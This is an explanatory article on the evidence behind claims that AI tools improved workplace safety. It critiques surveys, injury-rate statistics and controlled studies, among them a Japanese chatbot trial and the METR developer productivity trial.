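# Practitioner Opinion, Incident Records and Controlled Studies as Evidence That AI Changed Safety

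## How a claim that AI improved safety can be tested

Companies and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) for many safety tasks. Warehouse cameras detect people who step too close to a forklift, software in truck cabs monitors drivers' eyes for signs of sleep, and hospital systems scan patients' records for early signs of infection. Organisations that buy or sell these products often report that the systems made people safer. A typical claim is that "injuries fell by half after we installed AI cameras".

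Most readers will take that sentence to mean that the cameras caused the fall, though it literally gives only two counts and a date. The causal claim depends on how many injuries the same site would have had over the same months without the cameras, which nobody observed. Statisticians call this number the counterfactual. If the site had four injuries but would have had eight without the cameras, the cameras prevented four. If it would have had four anyway, they prevented none, even though injuries fell by half after the installation. A claim of harm, such as "Injuries rose after the robots arrived", also depends on what would have happened without the robots.

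### Three kinds of evidence

A perception survey asks people whether they think AI changed safety, without measuring harm. Using their answers as evidence about injuries requires assuming that they saw enough injuries to judge the rate, remember the earlier period fairly, have no reason to flatter or resent the system, and allowed for everything else that changed. The first condition is hard to meet. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026), private employers in the United States reported 2.3 cases per 100 full-time workers in 2025, counting injuries and illnesses that needed more than first aid. At that rate, a crew of ten has one case about every four years. If the rate halved, it would have one every eight or nine years, and nobody on the crew could tell the difference from experience. Surveys are better suited to other questions,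 such as whether workers trust the alarms, ignore them or cover the cameras.

Companies, regulators and insurers keep incident records, such as injury logs, crash reports and patient-safety reports. These records cover only events that somebody noticed, judged serious enough and wrote down. Anyone who uses them to compare safety before and after an AI system was introduced has to assume that the same share of events was recorded in both periods, that the amount of work stayed the same or was adjusted for, and that nothing else important changed.

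A controlled study compares people, sites or vehicles that have the AI with similar ones that don't, and uses the second group's results to estimate what would have happened without it. For example, a firm that puts AI cameras in ten of its twenty warehouses can use the other ten as the comparison group. The study counts as controlled even if the firm didn't choose the ten at random. The estimate is based on outcomes at real sites over the same months, but it assumes that the two groups would have had similar results if neither had the AI. The three kinds of evidence can overlap, because a controlled study of workplace injuries often takes its outcomes from ordinary incident records, and any fault in those records then affects the study.

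### Counting injuries against hours

Four injuries in a year may be a better or a worse result than eight, depending on how much work people did. Exposure is the amount of activity in which harm could have occurred, such as hours worked, miles driven or patients seen. A warehouse that drops its night shift will log fewer injuries even if every remaining hour is as dangerous as before. American employers allow for exposure with the total recordable incident rate, or TRIR:

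TRIR = (recordable injuries × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 people work in a year, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, so a TRIR of 2.0 means roughly two injuries per 100 full-time workers a year. Under US rules, an injury or illness is recordable if it leads to death, loss of consciousness, medical treatment beyond first aid, days off, restricted duties or a transfer to another job. A cut that needs a few stitches therefore adds as much to the rate as a death. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives 2025 rates of 0.3 for finance and insurance, 2.0 for construction and 4.4 for transportation and warehousing, so a company that shifts staff from its warehouses to its offices will lower its TRIR without making any job safer.

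Errors in reported hours distort injury rates as much as errors in injury counts do, but they get less attention. *Does OSHA's Injury Tracking Application Data Provide Reliable Representation* examined the yearly forms that employers sent to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, for 2016 to 2022. Some forms listed no employees or no hours. Others listed impossible totals, which in 2019 were large enough to lower the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) of the whole file to 0.02. Removing the implausible forms, about 13 percent of all forms in an average year, cut total hours by 47 percent on average and injury cases by less than 2.5 percent. Inflated hours make a workplace look safer than it is. The paper also treats the small change in cases as an argument against the common worry that employers leave injuries out. That does not follow,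 because removing forms with implausible hours cannot reveal injuries that employers never recorded.

### What else can move the count

Suppose the hours are right and the rate still fell. Several things apart from the cameras could have brought it down.

Confounding occurs when something else that affects injuries changes at the same time as the AI is introduced, or differs between sites with and without it. If a plant installs AI cameras in the same month that it replaces its oldest forklifts, and injuries then fall, the plant can't tell from its own log how much each change contributed.

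A background trend is a change over time that similar sites share whether or not they use AI. For example, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2.80 million recordable cases in private industry in 2022 and 2.41 million in 2025, a fall of 14 percent. Nearly nine tenths of the fall came from respiratory illnesses, which dropped from 365,000 cases to 17,500 as the COVID-19 pandemic receded, while injuries fell by less than 2 percent. TRIR counts both illnesses and injuries. A nursing home that installed an AI system at the end of 2024 would very likely have had a lower TRIR a year later, because illness cases in nursing and residential care fell by 60 percent in 2025, while injuries hardly changed.

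Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusually bad period to be followed by a more ordinary one without any intervention. It can make safety equipment look effective because managers tend to buy it after a bad year. A site whose true risk is steady at six injuries a year will, by chance alone, have eight or more in about one year out of four. If the manager orders cameras after such a year and they have no effect, the next year will still bring six injuries on average, a fall of at least a quarter. The Institute for Work & Health's *Regression to the mean* warns that the error of crediting the intervention is most likely when a programme selects people or organisations at the extremes, and it recommends removing the effect at the design stage by random assignment.

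The share of injuries that gets recorded can also change. Some injuries never enter the log, as when a worker bandages a cut hand at home because the crew would lose its safety bonus. *Does OSHA's Injury Tracking Application Data Provide Reliable Representation* cites earlier research in which employers' logs missed up to 70 percent of cases. If the missing share stays constant, two years can still be compared. For example, if injuries fall from eight to four and half are recorded each year, the recorded count also halves, from four to two. The comparison becomes misleading if the missing share changes. Workers who believe that the new cameras will be used against them may start hiding minor injuries, and the recorded rate will then fall while the real rate stays the same.

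A detection effect, by contrast, is a rise in recorded events that happens because people notice or report more of them, not because more occur. For example, a camera may catch a forklift brushing a pedestrian who would never have filed a report, which adds an incident to the site's record. Recorded incidents can therefore increase even when an AI system makes a workplace safer, so neither a rise nor a fall in the record is enough alone to show whether the system caused harm or benefit.

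### From eight injuries to four

The last influence is chance, which is often the largest in small workplaces. A site with 200 full-time workers, who together work 400,000 hours a year, might record 8 injuries in the year before the cameras and 4 in the year after. Its TRIR would fall from 8 × 200,000 ÷ 400,000 = 4.0 to 2.0, and the firm could truthfully announce that injuries had halved.

Suppose the cameras did nothing and the risk stayed constant. Because the hours were equal, each of the 12 injuries was as likely to happen in the first year as in the second, like heads or tails in a coin toss. Of the 4,096 equally likely sequences of 12 tosses, 794 put eight or more injuries in the first year, which is a probability of 0.19. An equally lopsided rise would also have caught people's attention, so the usual test counts both directions and doubles the figure to 0.39. This p-value is the probability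 of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 4 if nothing had changed. Researchers commonly require a p-value below 0.05 before they reject chance as the explanation. With 12 injuries, only a split of 10 to 2 or more uneven would meet that standard.

The calculation assumes that injuries happen independently of each other. Accidents that hurt several people at once violate this assumption and make uneven years even more common.

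At the usual 95 percent confidence level, these 12 injuries are compatible with anything from an 89 percent fall in the underlying rate to an 87 percent rise. They don't show that the cameras failed, and the site has learned very little about the cameras' effect. It would have learned just as little if the two counts had been reversed.

### How much of the injury rate is noise

The best-known study of the extent of this problem comes from the Construction Safety Research Alliance, a group of companies and academics based at the University of Colorado. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) examined whether TRIR is suitable for the purposes firms use it for, such as choosing contractors, paying bonuses and judging new safety measures. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021) published a peer-reviewed version under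 the same title.

Half of the work is mathematics and needs no injury data. It treats every hour of work as a trial with a tiny and constant chance of injury, so that the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare and independent events. From this one can work out which true rates would fit a given count. For events as rare as injuries, the method that the researchers recommend comes down to a short formula. With *x* recorded injuries, the 95 percent range for the count is

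*x* + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(*x* + 0.96)

and multiplying both ends by 200,000 and dividing by the hours turns it into a range for TRIR. For the site with the cameras, the first year's 4.0 becomes 2.0 to 7.9, and the second year's 2.0 becomes 0.8 to 5.1. A firm with a single injury in 200,000 hours has a TRIR of 1.0 and a range of 0.18 to 5.66. To pin down a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05 either way, Hallowell and colleagues calculate, a firm would need about 300 million hours, which is a year's work for 150,000 people. Many firms report the figure to two decimal places.

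For the empirical half, ten construction companies supplied monthly counts of recordable injuries, deaths and hours worked over 15 years. The researchers fitted several statistical models to each company's history, kept the best-fitting one, and used repeated resampling and simulation to test how well a company's past rate predicted its later one. They concluded that TRIR is 96 to 98 percent random, meaning that the best model predicted the observed rate in only 2 to 4 percent of trials. Past rates became reasonably predictive only with more than 100 months of data. The researchers also found no association between changes in TRIR and deaths. They advised firms not to use TRIR at all to measure the effect of a safety intervention, because crediting an intervention with a change takes controlled experiments and long runs of data, and few companies stay the same long enough to supply those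 runs.

Both versions of the study give the size of the dataset as 3.26 trillion hours, or about 217 billion a year, which is almost certainly wrong. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2025, with 2.41 million cases at a rate of 2.3, imply about 210 billion hours for the entire private sector of the United States, and ten construction firms cannot have worked more than that. The Construction Industry Institute gathered only 1.02 billion hours from 51 organisations for 2021. The most likely explanation seems to be that "trillion" was written instead of "billion", as 3.26 billion hours would give each firm about 11,000 full-time workers. The formula for the ranges does not depend on the dataset, so the error does not affect it. But the empirical findings probably rest on a thousandth of the hours reported, which matters most for deaths, the rarest event in the dataset. Finding no link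 among ten firms is also weak evidence that no link exists.

The figure of 96 to 98 percent describes monthly rates at single companies. A site with eight injuries a year averages less than one a month, and a rate computed from zeros and ones varies widely. Combining more months or more sites smooths out this variation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could report a 3.0 percent fall in the national count between 2024 and 2025 as statistically significant because the count exceeds two million cases. If the halving in the example had come from ten such sites, with injuries falling from 80 to 40, the p-value would have been below 0.001.

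### What large datasets can still show

The finding about deaths has drawn most of the attention because it contradicts the "safety triangle", an idea proposed in the 1930s by Herbert Heinrich, a writer on industrial accidents. He proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 incidents without injury. Many firms have since taken a falling TRIR as a sign that deaths will fall too.

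Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested the idea on many more workplaces, using data from 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year. They asked whether the incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next. Each type of incident did when analyzed separately. Each additional permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death the following year by 6.6, each injury with lost or restricted days by 1.10, and each lesser reportable injury by 1.19.

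When all the incident types were put into one model together with the hours worked, the multiplier for ordinary injuries, with or without lost days, shrank to 1.01, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Large mines have more injuries and more deaths because more people work there, and this had confounded the simpler comparison. Severe harm kept some of its predictive value. The multiplier for a disabling injury was still 1.37, and mines that had lost more than 100 working days to injury in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year as mines with similar hours that had lost none.

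The second result deserves some caution because Yorio and Moore settled on their bands of lost days after trying several groupings, and their models do not separate coal mines from sand and gravel pits, which differ in much besides size. But the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both, a count of ordinary recordable injuries does little to help predict deaths once the hours worked are known. In the mine data, the severity of injuries does help, given thousands of workplaces and more than a decade of records. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a later paper on data from the same mining regulator, also concluded, with significant caveats, that lesser incidents can predict deaths at a mine in the following year.

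No single employer has 27,446 sites. Counting only deaths would not help, because deaths are rarer than recordable injuries and their rate is even less stable, as Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023) point out in *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments*. The usual solution is a surrogate measure, which stands in for harm and is easier to count. For example, the number of times a camera records somebody walking into a forklift's lane can stand in for the number of people hit by forklifts. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell propose a more careful surrogate, the share of life-threatening hazards on a site that have a safeguard which works even when a worker makes a mistake. In their worked case, a crew lifting a shelter over a pipe faced nine such hazards and had safeguards against five, a score of 56 percent. Observers can collect these scores every day, which solves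 the problem of small numbers, but only data on deaths can show whether sites with better scores have fewer deaths. AI systems produce many surrogates because every alert can be counted, but a fall in alerts may mean safer behaviour, a change in the software's settings or a dirty lens.

### Designs that supply a comparison

If the counterfactual is the missing number, study designs differ mainly in where they get it.

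An uncontrolled before-after study compares a site with its own past. The fall from eight injuries to four comes from such a comparison, and any of the influences described so far could have contributed to it.

A difference-in-differences study subtracts the change at sites without the AI from the change at sites with it. If a sister site of the same size had no cameras and went from eight injuries to six, the estimated effect of the cameras is two fewer injuries, rather than the four given by the simple before-and-after comparison. The subtraction removes any trend that both sites share, but it doesn't remove chance variation, and the second site's count adds more.

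An interrupted time series tests for a break in level or slope at the date the cameras were installed, using many readings from before and after, such as three years of monthly counts on each side. The long run of earlier data shows whether the last year before installation was unusually bad. The method cannot separate the effect of the cameras from that of new forklifts that arrived in the same month.

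In a randomised trial, a lottery decides who gets the AI. Any differences between the groups at the start, measured or not, are then due to chance, and the p-value takes account of how large a chance difference could be. A firm often cannot randomise individual workers, because cameras over a loading bay, for example, watch everybody in it. A cluster-randomised trial randomly assigns whole sites, wards or depots instead. Workers at one site share a manager and a floor plan, and their injuries tend to rise and fall together, so 2,000 workers at four sites provide much less information than 2,000 individually randomised workers would.

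A stepped rollout gives the AI to every site in stages, and the sites still waiting serve as the comparison group. Firms find this easier to accept than leaving some sites out permanently. It works best when the order is random, because managers might otherwise start with the worst or most enthusiastic sites. The analysis must also adjust for calendar time, because more sites have the AI in the later months, when any background trend has had longer to affect the results.

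Injury logs can give a usable answer inside such a design. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes a study by David Levine, Matthew Johnson and Michael Toffel of an OSHA programme that used a lottery to choose which hazardous workplaces to inspect. Among 13,251 workplaces, those chosen had 3 percent fewer injuries that led to days off work than those not chosen, averaged over the inspection year and the next three years (p = 0.07). Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, calls the result highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence. About a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected, and about a quarter of those not chosen were inspected within three years, so the effect of an actual inspection may be somewhat larger. The programme targeted workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, so some regression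 to the mean would be expected even without inspections. The workplaces not chosen would have regressed in the same way, so comparing the two groups cancels it out. A before-and-after comparison of the inspected workplaces alone would have included that improvement in the estimated effect of inspections.

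## What surveys say about AI tools for workplace safety

In January 2025, 73 percent of the American small businesses that used AI told Pie Insurance that their workplaces had become safer, according to Claims Journal. When Gallup asked employees about the benefits of AI in 2024, only 6 percent mentioned better safety, as Yaniz reported in *AI's Impact on Workplace Safety Remains Limited, Survey Says*. Both surveys measured perceptions rather than injuries, and both figures can be accurate records of what people answered.

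Companies that sell to safety managers paid for most of the surveys. The *2025 State of Workplace Safety Report* (2025) comes from Pie, which sells insurance to small businesses. HSM's *AI is safety opportunity, but UK workers unconvinced* (2025) reports a survey sponsored by Rapid Global, and FMJ's *Frontline workers trust AI and automation to keep them safe* (2025) reports results from SafetyCulture. Both companies sell safety software. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) reports figures from Tradesafe, a supplier of safety equipment. *The Safety Shift* (2026) was produced by Wolters Kluwer, another software seller, with the National Safety Council, an American nonprofit. Besides Gallup, the exceptions are the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP), whose survey is covered in Occupational Health & Safety's *ASSP Survey Finds AI Adoption Growing in Workplace Safety*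 (2026), and the Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research centre that summarised its own survey in *Differences in firm-level AI use for health and safety* (2025). A sponsor can influence results without falsifying them, because it decides whom to ask and which answers to announce.

| Survey | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Pie Insurance | 1,018 owners and decision-makers at US firms with 2 to 500 employees, January 2025 | 73% of firms using AI reported better safety |
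| Gallup, as reported by Yaniz | US employees, 2024 | 6% reported better safety |
| Institute for Work & Health | 810 people with safety duties in Ontario and British Columbia, summer 2024 | About a quarter said their organisation used AI for health and safety |
| SafetyCulture, in FMJ | UK frontline workers, spring 2025 | 76% trusted AI and automation to keep them safe |
| Rapid Global, in HSM | 504 UK managers and 503 workers, August 2025 | 36% of managers and 16% of workers believed AI would reduce safety risks |
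| Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council | 1,053 US safety leaders, February and March 2026 | 30% named predicting and preventing incidents as AI's top benefit |
| ASSP, in Occupational Health & Safety | Nearly 1,000 safety professionals, July and August 2026 | 86% said their organisation was piloting or expanding AI |
| Tradesafe, in EHS Today | Workers and safety professionals, 2026 | 20% of workers had witnessed an adverse outcome linked to an error in an AI-written safety document |

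### How 73 percent and 6 percent can both be accurate

Pie's figure covers only businesses that use AI, while Gallup's appears to cover all employees, but this difference is not the main reason for the gap. In Pie's sample, 44 percent of businesses used AI, so those reporting better safety made up about 32 percent of the whole sample (0.44 × 0.73), which is still about five times Gallup's figure. Den Houter reports in *AI in the Workplace*, Gallup's own account of its survey, that nearly seven in ten employees never used AI in their role. If the 6 percent refers to all employees, and only users reported gains, then about a fifth of users saw safety improve, compared with 73 percent of the AI-using businesses in Pie's sample.

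The 6 percent is probably a share of employees who use AI. Den Houter writes, under a heading about those employees, that 45 percent of employees became more productive because of AI. That cannot mean 45 percent of all employees if only about 30 percent used AI. Yaniz quotes the same 45 percent alongside the 6 percent, apparently from the same list of benefits, so the two figures presumably share a base. Some doubt remains because Yaniz also attributes the low ranking of safety to the human resources chiefs of Fortune 500 companies, whom Gallup also polled. Gallup's article also gives 6 percent as the share of employees who feel very comfortable using AI at work, a separate finding that is easy to confuse with this one.

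The jobs people did are a better explanation. In Gallup's survey, 81 percent of production and frontline workers never used AI, compared with 54 percent of white-collar workers, so office staff were overrepresented among the users. Someone who drafts letters with a chatbot in an insurance office faces almost no injury risk that AI could reduce, and would have little reason to mention safety however good the tool was. The survey also predates much of the growth in AI use. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that by February 2026 half of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year.

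Pie surveyed the people responsible for their firm's insurance, who may well have chosen the AI themselves. It did not ask which products they used, so a firm could count as an AI user because it had cameras watching for unsafe behaviour or because the owner had asked ChatGPT for a safety checklist. Claims Journal does not give the wording of the safety question. It reports that 97 percent of the same businesses said AI had made them more efficient, and respondents that positive about efficiency are likely to have been generous about safety too.

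Pie's respondents also seem to have defined injury broadly. Three quarters of the businesses reported at least one injury in the past year. At the national rate of 2.3 recordable cases per 100 workers, a firm would need about 60 full-time employees to have a 75 percent chance of at least one. The sample may have leaned towards larger firms, but the owners probably also counted events that would not enter an official log, since they named mental-health-related injuries most often. As an insurer, Pie could look for an effect of AI in its customers' claims. So far, it has not seen premium discounts for small businesses that use AI in their safety programmes.

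The questions also differed in format. Gallup's respondents appear to have chosen from a list of improvements that also included productivity, creativity, quality, job security and ethics. Pie asked about AI in a 15-minute survey on workplace safety, when respondents were already thinking about injuries.

### Managers, workers and the word "trust"

The British surveys show more clearly how respondents' positions and the wording of questions affect answers, because they took place in the same country within a few months of each other. Rapid Global asked managers and workers the same questions. It found that 36 percent of managers expected AI to reduce risks, compared with 16 percent of workers. The margin of error for this gap is about 5 percentage points either way, so chance does not explain it. Managers were also four times as likely to say that their business already used AI for safety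 (32 percent to 8 percent), possibly because they know about software that workers do not see. The two groups may also have come from different firms, in which case part of the gap is not due to rank.

SafetyCulture's 76 percent also came from frontline workers, yet it is nearly five times the 16 percent that Rapid Global found among workers. Builders Merchants News (2025) describes what appears to be the same SafetyCulture survey, with 1,003 respondents between 28 March and 4 April 2025. The most likely reason for the gap is the wording. SafetyCulture asked about trusting AI and automation to keep people safe, while Rapid Global asked whether AI will reduce risks. A worker may trust a robot not to hit anyone without expecting it to prevent accidents that would otherwise happen. Only 34 percent in the SafetyCulture survey believed that AI would make work safer by predicting and preventing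 accidents, which is closer to what Rapid Global asked. Automation Magazine's *New findings released for this week's World Day for Safety and Health* reports that 57 percent of frontline workers trusted AI to provide insights or instructions but not to make decisions, and that more than a third worried that unreliable technology would itself create hazards.

All of these questions concern trust or the future, so no answer to them, however favourable, is a report that anybody avoided an injury.

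### What safety professionals report

Safety professionals know more about injuries than most employees, since many of them keep the injury logs, but surveys of them have mostly asked about AI adoption. In the survey by Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council, only 2 percent of respondents said their organisation did not use AI for safety. A fifth reported extensive use, 62 percent moderate or limited use, and 16 percent pilots or exploration. In Canada, about half of respondents said in 2024 that their organisations did not use AI for safety at all. Adoption has surely grown since then, but the American survey also counted pilots as use and recruited leaders in industries such as mining, chemicals and energy.

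Thirty percent of respondents named predicting and preventing incidents as the main benefit of AI, from a short list that also included more efficient reporting, faster decisions and the ability to process more information. One percent saw no major benefit. Each person apparently gave one answer, since the shares add up to about 100. The question asked what AI is good for, so a manager whose site had as many injuries as before could honestly choose any of the four benefits. Asked separately about the best ways to prevent deaths and serious incidents, respondents ranked analysing the hazards of each job first and leadership training second. Fifty-one percent worried that people would rely on AI instead of their own judgement.

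ASSP's figure of 86 percent combines organisations that are discovering and piloting AI with those that are expanding it. Two thirds of these organisations had started within the previous two years. That is very little time to learn anything from injury counts, since Hallowell and colleagues needed more than 100 months of data before construction firms' past injury rates became reasonably predictive. As barriers to adoption, 74 percent of respondents cited limited or early-stage investment and 62 percent cited data quality, which would also limit any attempt to measure results. ASSP nevertheless warned that organisations not yet using AI risk falling behind their peers. The survey supports this warning about adoption, but it gives no reason to think those peers have fewer injuries.

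The software company VelocityEHS reported a similar gap after surveying 1,008 safety professionals in March 2026. Canadian Occupational Safety's *AI wins safety leaders' trust as returns lag behind adoption* describes trust as outpacing measurable returns. The company's chief executive told the magazine that trust has to come before adoption. If so, survey respondents who use these tools trusted them before adopting them.

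### A survey that points to harm

Tradesafe's finding that 20 percent of workers had witnessed an adverse outcome needs the same scrutiny as Pie's 73 percent. "Adverse outcome" could mean anything from a delayed job to an amputated finger. The figure also counts witnesses rather than events, so if a faulty AI-written procedure causes one accident in front of 50 workers, all 50 could report it. People also copy outdated rules and leave out steps when they write documents. Without a comparable figure for those documents, the finding can't show whether AI made the documents worse.

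Other parts of the survey are more informative because they cover things people can observe directly. Thirty-six percent of workers had come across AI-generated safety documents with faults such as missing steps, vague instructions or outdated requirements. Only 23 percent of safety professionals said such documents get an independent review before use, and only 18 percent of workers said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors. An error in an unchecked procedure for shutting off and locking a machine before repairs could plausibly cause a serious injury. The survey gives companies good reason to review their documents, but it does not show how often the errors hurt anyone.

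### Dangerous workplaces adopt more AI

The Canadian survey helps to explain why the opinions and injury rates of AI users can't be taken at face value. Organisations that used AI for health and safety were more than three times as likely as those that did not to be highly hazardous workplaces, and 2.5 times as likely to have 500 or more employees. Jetha, Lee and colleagues (2025) fitted a logistic regression in *Landscape of artificial intelligence use for occupational health and safety practice*, the paper behind the institute's summary, so these multiples seem to be odds ratios. If half of one group has some characteristic, an odds ratio of three means that three quarters of the other group has it, which is only 1.5 times the share. The paper puts the share of respondents whose firms used AI at 29 percent, slightly more than the "about a quarter" in the summary.

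This pattern of adoption can make a useless tool look harmful. Suppose there are 200 firms of equal size. The 100 hazardous ones have six recordable cases per 100 workers a year, and the 100 ordinary ones have two. If 45 of the hazardous firms and 20 of the ordinary ones install AI, and it has no effect on injuries, the 65 adopters will average 4.8 cases and the other 135 firms 3.6. A comparison that didn't allow for the hazards would suggest that AI raises injuries by nearly a third. Statisticians call this problem selection, and it arises here because hazardous firms were more likely to install AI in the first place.

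Selection affects opinions in the opposite direction. Respondents whose organisations used AI were more than three times as likely as the others to think that it makes workplaces safer and reduces injuries. Arif Jetha, who led the study, suggests that users may know more about the technology and have had better experiences with it. People who already believed in AI may also have been quicker to buy it. Most of the respondents were supervisors, senior managers or executives, and some will have been judging their own decisions. A firm that tried a tool and dropped it would count as a non-user, which removes some of the bad experiences from the group of users. The survey took place once, in summer 2024, so it cannot show whether respondents formed their good opinion of AI before or after their organisations adopted it.

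Someone could therefore use injury rates from these firms to argue that AI is dangerous, and opinions from the same firms to argue that it works. Neither argument would be sound unless it accounted for how the firms came to adopt AI.

### When the same person rates the technology and the result

Some academic studies estimate how strongly workers' views of a technology are related to their views of safety. Workers rate several statements about the technology, such as "the monitoring system warns me in time", and several about safety, such as "my team has few accidents". Researchers then fit a structural equation model, which treats each group of answers as an imperfect measure of one underlying quantity, such as monitoring quality or safety. They draw arrows from supposed causes to supposed effects, and the software calculates a path coefficient for each arrow. A coefficient of 0.4 means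 that workers who rate the technology one standard deviation higher rate safety 0.4 standard deviations higher on average, when any other causes in the model are held constant.

The same person supplies both ratings, so that person's general attitude can influence both. This is same-respondent bias, which methodologists usually call common method bias. Suppose 400 coal miners fill in such a questionnaire at a mine where AI monitoring has no effect on accidents. Miners who are content with their employer will tend to give higher ratings on everything, and those with a grievance will tend to give lower ones. If this attitude accounts for 40 percent of the variation in each rating, and nothing else connects them, the two ratings will have a correlation of 0.4, with a p-value far below 0.001. The researchers would then find a strong and highly significant path from AI to safety where no effect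 exists.

Adding an intermediate step to the model does not help. Suppose the researchers also measure "safety awareness" to explain how AI improves safety, and the miners' attitude affects those answers just as much as the others. All three pairs of ratings will correlate at 0.4. The model will then show a direct effect of AI on safety of 0.29 and an indirect effect through awareness of 0.11. The researchers will seem to have found a mechanism, even though they have only measured the miners' attitude three times.

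Fit statistics, which researchers often cite in defence of such models, measure how closely a model reproduces the correlations between the answers. A model with three quantities and an arrow between each pair reproduces those correlations exactly, whichever way the arrows point. A model in which the miners liked the technology because their mine was already safe would therefore fit just as well. Researchers choose the direction based on their theory or on information outside the questionnaire, such as which change came first.

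Simpler surveys have the same weakness. Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council report that 96 percent of organisations with high AI adoption were culturally ready for it, compared with 64 percent of those with low or no adoption, but the same person judged both adoption and readiness. People can also misjudge a tool even when they don't want to make it look good, and researchers have tested this in experiments with software developers. A mine could avoid much of the problem by checking the miners' ratings of the technology against the mine's injury log, though it would still need a comparison group.

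### The search for studies that measured injuries

Jetha, Bakhtari and colleagues (2025), in *Do occupational health and safety tools that utilize artificial intelligence have a measurable impact*, looked for studies published from 2018 onwards that examined a specific AI safety tool in use at work, made some kind of comparison and reported injuries, illnesses or deaths. They selected 359 of 1,255 articles to read in full, and only two met the criteria. They scored each on 23 questions about its methods, and neither reached the 85 percent required for a high quality rating. They rated one medium and the other low, and drew only on the medium one.

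About a tenth of the articles that Jetha and colleagues rejected after a full reading, or roughly 36, concerned AI safety tools in workplaces but had evidently measured something other than the effect on workers' health. The review also left out company and government reports that had not appeared in journals, and any study that did not explicitly mention AI, so it may have missed some evidence. Jetha and colleagues conclude that it may be premature to recommend the widespread use of AI for workplace safety. They found a lack of evidence in either direction, so the review does not support the view that the tools fail.

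The reviewers last updated their search in January 2024, so it misses nearly three years of research and most of the tools that companies now use. Jetha, Crouch and colleagues still described the research on what AI means for workers' health as minimal in *Artificial intelligence in the workplace* (December 2025). They plan to repeat a broader search, covering stress and well-being as well as injuries, every six to twelve months for ten years.

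The medium-quality study was a randomised trial by Anan and colleagues, published in 2021. It involved 94 engineers and clerical workers in Japan who had stiff or painful necks, shoulders or backs. For 12 weeks, 48 of them received daily messages from a chatbot on their phones. It suggested stretches and other exercises that took no more than a minute, answered questions, and encouraged people who had stopped to start again. The other 46 kept to the company's usual routine of about three minutes of exercise during a break.

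Over 12 weeks, the share of people with severe symptoms fell from 77 to 33 percent in the chatbot group and from 76 to 67 percent in the control group, which followed its usual routine. The fall was 35 percentage points larger in the chatbot group. In that group, 75 percent said their pain had improved, compared with 7 percent of the control group. The review reports this difference as an odds ratio of 43, with a 95 percent range from 11 to 164. The percentages correspond to 36 of 48 people and 3 of 46, so the chatbot users were about 11 times as likely to report an improvement, not 43 times. The review's table also lists an odds ratio of −1.12, which is presumably a difference between average pain scores, since an odds ratio cannot be negative.

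The 75 percent is close to the 73 percent of Pie's AI-using businesses that reported better safety. In the Japanese trial, only 7 percent of a control group asked the same question reported an improvement, which suggests that few people would have done so without the chatbot. Pie's sample included about 570 businesses that did not use AI. If 70 percent of them had also reported safer workplaces over the same period, the 73 percent would mean very little, but it would deserve serious attention if only 10 percent had, though selection could still explain part of the gap.

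Self-report is also a more reasonable measure in the trial than in the surveys. Only the sufferer can rate pain, whereas the surveys relied on owners' impressions of the injury rate, even though injuries can be counted. But the trial's participants knew whether they had the chatbot, and those who had received daily encouragement for 12 weeks may have felt obliged to report progress. The trial also compared the chatbot with the company's exercise break, not with daily reminders written by a physiotherapist, so it cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of daily prompts.

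## Studies that recorded both opinion and outcome: software developers and Kenyan clinics

If users can't tell whether an AI tool worked, a favourable survey of them is not evidence that it did. Researchers can test whether users can tell by asking them how a tool affected their work and also measuring its effect. Few studies have done both, and some of the most informative come from software development and from primary care in Kenya.

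### Developers who thought they were faster

The clearest mismatch between belief and result comes from a trial that measured speed, not safety. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI helped skilled programmers finish their work sooner. The researchers, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had spent an average of five years on the large open-source projects used in the trial.

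Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The equivalent of a coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because the tasks were listed first, nobody could make AI look productive by splitting one job into several. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available in early 2025.

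Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took them 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with a 95 percent range from 2 to 39 percent longer. Outside experts who read a description of the trial also wrongly predicted savings. The 34 economists predicted 39 percent, and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38 percent.

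The measured times were the developers' own reports of how long they had worked on each task, and they could keep track of those hours. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the measured times, so they also had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. But they misjudged the difference between the time a task took with AI and the time it would have taken without it. No developer did the same task both ways, so none of them observed that difference.

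Careful records would hardly have helped an individual developer. Each finished about 15 tasks, a sixteenth of the total, and an estimate from so few would have a range about four times as wide as the full study's, from roughly a third less time with AI to more than twice as much. Developers had to rely on their impressions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work.

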